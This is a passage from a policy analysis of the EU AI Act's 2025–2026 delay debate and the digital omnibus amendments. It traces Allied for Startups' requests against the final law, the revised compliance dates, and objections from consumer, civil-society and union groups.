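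The argument is much weaker for general-purpose models. On 10 July, hours before the Commission released the code, Caroli and Uuk (2025) answered the two industry letters in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a group that is concerned with risks from advanced AI and had taken part in drafting the code. Caroli and Uuk pointed out that the duties came from the Act, not from the code, and that companies had known the August 2025 date for about a year. Few companies faced the strictest duties, and many of them had already published safety frameworks under commitments they made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Caroli and Uuk argued that a delay would penalise companies that had prepared on time.

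This answers the largest developers' complaints better than everyone else's. Knowing a date is of limited use to a company that does not know what it will have to do, and on 3 July drafters had presented only an overview of the final code. Vestbee's *EU AI Act takes effect, and startups push back* (2025) notes that founders plan hiring and data purchases months ahead. Companies that fine-tune models had an even stronger complaint, because the clarification AFS had requested for them in April came only 15 days before the duties began.

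But the Commission's guidelines left most of those companies outside the rules, and the others still had a year before any fines, so a two-year stop would have done little for a typical startup. By late July, most of the documents on general-purpose models that the startups and the Champions had said were missing had appeared. The complaint about high-risk standards was as strong as before, and Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, was still making it on 10 October, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

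Critics also answered that complaint by saying industry had caused the delay it wanted relief from. The civil-society signatories wrote that companies were "mainly responsible" for the late standards. They cited work by Corporate Europe Observatory on industry's influence over the standards process, but offered no evidence on who had slowed it down. Influence alone doesn't show that industry caused the delay, since a company that dominates a committee may want it to finish quickly. The deadlines may simply have been too short. Kai Zenner, who works for the German MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that Voss and others had warned of this during the negotiations because the technology was changing so fast. Even if large companies did slow the work, a startup with no one on the committees would be suffering from a delay it hadn't caused.

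If duties begin only when standards are ready, companies that dislike the duties benefit from slow standards. Bertuzzi raised this danger in June, and Standerski acknowledged that some people expected a conditional date never to arrive. Others had told Standerski that a fixed delay, such as six months, would leave everyone in the same position when it ended. Virkkunen thought the debate alone had made companies less willing to engage with the process, because they were uncertain about the dates. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara considered a delay acceptable but worried, the IAPP reported, that the Act would lose the momentum it needed to work if the delay was long.

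## The digital omnibus and what became of the requests

In July 2025 the Commission refused to delay the AI Act, but in November it proposed delaying part of it. The July decision concerned the duties on general-purpose models, which were then four weeks away and which the November bill did not postpone. The bill would postpone the high-risk duties, which were still more than eight months away, so Parliament and the Council had time to change the law before those duties applied.

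The bill was part of the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, cybersecurity and AI. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) links the package to a 2024 report on European competitiveness in which Mario Draghi warned that complex laws were stifling innovation and growth. The Commission invited evidence in September and October 2025. Some respondents opposed any delay. *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), by the civil-liberties group Liberties, urged the Commission to reject "out of hand" the calls to stop the clock.

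### What AFS asked for in autumn 2025

AFS replied on 14 October with *A simplified digital single market for innovation and growth* (2025). It asked the Commission to propose no new digital laws until companies and authorities had finished implementing the existing ones, arguing that founders were already adapting to several large laws at once, including the AI Act, the Data Act and the Digital Services Act.

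A halt on these terms could have lasted a long time. Some duties under the AI Act were not due to begin until August 2027, and national authorities may take years to settle on a common interpretation. In the meantime the Commission could not have proposed the Digital Fairness Act, the consumer law whose limits on advertising worried AFS.

AFS also wanted an innovation "stress test" for new proposals. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, would have considered whether a law might hold startups back or drive them abroad.

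On the AI Act, AFS pointed out that startups had little time to prepare, because the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 and the standards were unfinished. It asked for practical compliance tools, the same interpretation in every country and consistency with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It did not ask for a delay. A day earlier it had joined a broader appeal, the Lisbon S9+ Declaration, which AFS lists under the subtitle "Making Europe the AI and Startup Continent".

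The Commission published its bill on 19 November, and Allied for Startups responded the same day. It welcomed "more realistic timelines" for high-risk systems and approved of linking the duties to the availability of standards. But it regretted that startups were still not a separate legal category and that the Commission had ignored its call for a halt. The package even proposed a new law, on digital wallets that businesses could use for official paperwork, according to the European Commission's *Digital Package*.

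### From a conditional date to a fixed one

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) tied the start of the high-risk duties to a Commission decision. According to the compliance website Agent Liability EU, the duties could begin early if the Commission confirmed that standards and other tools were adequate. Without such a decision, they would begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

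Small-business groups disagreed about this. SMEunited's president, Petri Salminen, said that small firms needed clear rules and suitable tools before they started work on compliance, according to EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025). The German AI Association, KI Bundesverband (2026), wanted fixed dates in the law itself, arguing that companies could not plan around a decision whose timing was up to the Commission. Companies knew the latest possible date but not the earliest, so a cautious company would have had to prepare for the earliest.

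Allied for Startups (AFS) published its position on the omnibus on 17 March 2026. By then it wanted fixed dates too, although in November it had praised the link to standards. AFS also asked legislators to recognise high-growth companies explicitly, because definitions based on size overlook firms that expand quickly with thin margins and small legal teams. Its third request was a clear legal basis for using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias.

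Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March, nine days after AFS published its paper. The law firm A&O Shearman reported that both Parliament and the Council replaced the conditional start with fixed dates, using the Commission's two final deadlines. Others had asked for the same change, so its adoption is not evidence of AFS's influence.

### The joint statements of 2026

AFS signed none of the three main joint industry statements that spring, although several of its partners from 2025 did. Bitkom and Ametic, which had signed the April 2025 statement on the code, also signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) of 12 March. The signatories wanted a separate bill for the delay alone, which legislators could pass quickly, as they had done with the sustainability rules a year earlier. They also wanted to move whole industries, such as medical technology, out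 of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules.

CCIA Europe, DOT Europe and ITI, which had signed the May 2025 statement with AFS, also signed BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) of 10 April. The signatories welcomed the fixed dates and asked for a 12-month grace period for labelling AI-generated content. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) of May concerned the separate omnibus on data and cybersecurity. Danish Entrepreneurs, an AFS member, signed it, but AFS did not.

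### How the bill became law

Negotiators had hoped to agree in late April, but they disagreed over how the Act should treat products that already have their own safety laws (Mondaq, 2026). Parliament wanted the AI requirements for all these products to come through the product laws instead of directly from the AI Act. The compromise of 7 May made this change only for machinery. For the other products, the Commission must identify by 2 August 2027 where an existing law gives equal protection, so that companies need not do the same work twice.

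Member states' ambassadors confirmed the deal on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

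| What begins | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
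| Deadline for each country to have a regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

### What the delay means for a maker of hiring software

A startup whose software screens job applications now has 16 more months to comply, and so do the employers that use it. The DIGITALEUROPE statement gives an idea of what this is worth. It cites the Commission's original impact assessment, which put the cost of compliance for a small or medium-sized company at up to €319,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year after that. At the upper figure, 16 months without the yearly cost would save the startup:

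€150,000 × 16/12 = €200,000

A later deadline does not reduce the cost of complying, as ACT (2026), the app developers' association, noted after the law took effect. The DIGITALEUROPE signatories also cited an initial cost of €600,000, including certification and staff, from a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. The association had signed the 2025 demand for a two-year stop, and the investor General Catalyst had led the initiative behind it, so the estimate calls for some caution.

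Besides giving startups more time, the delay may exempt some of their products from the high-risk duties. Under Article 111, a startup that lawfully sells or puts into service even one unit before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that type and model afterwards without meeting those duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The original cut-off was 2 August 2026, so the omnibus extended the exemption to products launched during the extra 16 months.

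How much this helps depends on how often the startup changes its software. Fixing a bug would probably not count as a significant change, but adding a feature that scores video interviews probably would. If the startup designs the tool for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it changes nothing.

The exemption fits poorly with AFS's argument that fixed dates would help startups build safeguards into products "from the outset". A company that launches just before the deadline can avoid the duties for longer than one that waits until its safeguards are ready.

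Some of the help for small companies will also come later. Member states have an extra year to open their regulatory sandboxes. If a country uses the full year, the hiring startup will have only four months in the sandbox before its duties begin. The AI Office may open an EU-wide sandbox with priority access for startups, which ACT counts as a gain. But it would cover only systems that the AI Office supervises itself, mainly those built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. A startup that builds its hiring tool on another company's model would not normally qualify.

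### The general-purpose duties stayed in place

Legislators did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended article. ACT lists relief from these duties among its unmet requests, but AFS did not ask for any in its three papers on the omnibus.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks later. The Office uses such requests to gather evidence, and they are not findings that a company has broken the law.

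The omnibus did change how authorities supervise products built on these models. The AI Office alone supervises a hiring tool that a large model developer sells based on its own model, while a national authority supervises a competing tool that a startup builds on the same model. The startup may therefore still face the differing national interpretations that AFS complained about in October.

Another amendment could help companies that build on someone else's model. Article 25 requires the supplier of a model and the maker of a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. But the rule is among the duties postponed to December 2027, so until then the hiring startup has to rely on its contract and on the information that model providers must already provide under Article 53.

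### AFS's requests and the final law

AFS got most of what it asked for on timing and bias. It got less on recognition of startups, and neither of its requests about future legislation is in the law.

| AFS's request | When | What the law or package contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to new digital laws | October and November 2025 | No halt; the package proposed a new law on business wallets | Not met |
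| Innovation test for new proposals | October 2025 | No such test in the AI omnibus | Not met |
| Realistic timing for high-risk duties | October 2025 | 16 more months for uses such as hiring, 12 for regulated products | Met |
| Practical compliance tools for startups | October 2025 | A simplified form and several sets of guidance, which the Commission must produce | Partly met |
| Consistency with the GDPR | October 2025 | Rules on bias data and overlapping impact assessments | Partly met |
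| Clear, fixed timelines | March 2026 | Two fixed dates, with no conditional start | Met |
| Recognition of startups and high-growth firms | November 2025 and March 2026 | Some relief extended to larger growing firms; no definition of a startup | Partly met |
| Legal basis for using sensitive data to correct bias | March 2026 | Article 4a | Met |

The innovation test was unlikely to appear in an amendment to the AI Act, because the test concerns how the Commission prepares other laws. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted something similar elsewhere.

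The law does not create the separate startup category that AFS wanted. It repeatedly mentions "SMEs, including start-ups", but defines SMEs by size and does not define startups. Some of the relief now also covers small mid-caps, which ACT describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and under €150 million in turnover. A startup that outgrows the SME limits can therefore still use the simplified form for technical documentation, which addresses AFS's concern about rapid growth.

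Small mid-caps do not get all the relief. Only SMEs can use the simplified version of the quality management system, the internal procedures that a provider must have, and only if they have no "partner" or "linked" enterprises. A young company with a large corporate shareholder may therefore not qualify.

The bias provision goes further. AFS had argued that startups were working in a legal grey zone, although the original Act already gave providers of high-risk systems a legal basis to use sensitive data. Article 4a extends that basis to other AI systems and models and to companies that use high-risk systems. Companies can also rely on it now, before the high-risk duties start. The hiring startup, for example, can use data on applicants' ethnic origin to check whether its software gives some groups lower scores. It must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data,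 would not be enough. It must also restrict access, delete the data afterwards and keep other parties from seeing it, which could make it difficult to hire an outside auditor.

Two days after its March paper, AFS published *AFS' Position on the Digital Fitness Check*. The paper addressed the Commission's wider review of digital law and again called for rules designed around high-growth companies. As of 8 July 2026, AFS's news page listed no later paper on the AI omnibus. It is unclear whether AFS has commented on the law since it took effect.

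### Objections to the omnibus

Amnesty International and EDRi asked the Commission in July 2025 not to postpone any part of the Act, but the high-risk rules were postponed. The consumer organisation BEUC also tried to stop the change. In a letter of 16 December 2025, it urged member states to oppose further deregulation that would strengthen large technology companies from outside Europe, according to Agence Europe's *BEUC urges Member States not to back European Commission’s digital simplification package*.

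The delay leaves the people the rules are meant to protect with fewer safeguards until December 2027. For example, an applicant rejected by screening software cannot rely on the Act's requirements for data quality and human oversight until then, although data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply.

Legislators answered in the preamble to the amending law that, without standards and national authorities, the original date would have sharply raised costs and put the effective application of the rules at risk. They also said that the changes would not lower protection. The first argument is a good reason to give companies more time to prove compliance, but a weaker reason to suspend the duties themselves, since a company can test its software for bias without a finished standard. As for the second, the rules will eventually protect people about as well as before, but they will not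 apply for 16 months. The law does add one protection, a ban from 2 December 2026 on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

Trade unionists object to the change for machinery. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and does not brake, leaving no record of what went wrong. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the machinery rules. The other product rules begin at the same time, so machinery will fall behind only if the Commission is late. Ståhl and Romani also warn against narrowing the definition of a safety component any further. The definition still covers emergency braking, because it includes any component meant to prevent risks to people's safety.

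Others think the omnibus changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". This is partly right for the hiring startup, which gets simpler paperwork but must still manage risks, check its data and provide for human oversight.

The fixed dates could also bring back the problem they were meant to solve. According to the preamble, the Commission should have standards and guidance ready in time, but the duties will begin on 2 December 2027 whether or not they are ready. The Commission's guidance on monitoring products after they go on sale is due on 2 September 2027, only three months earlier.
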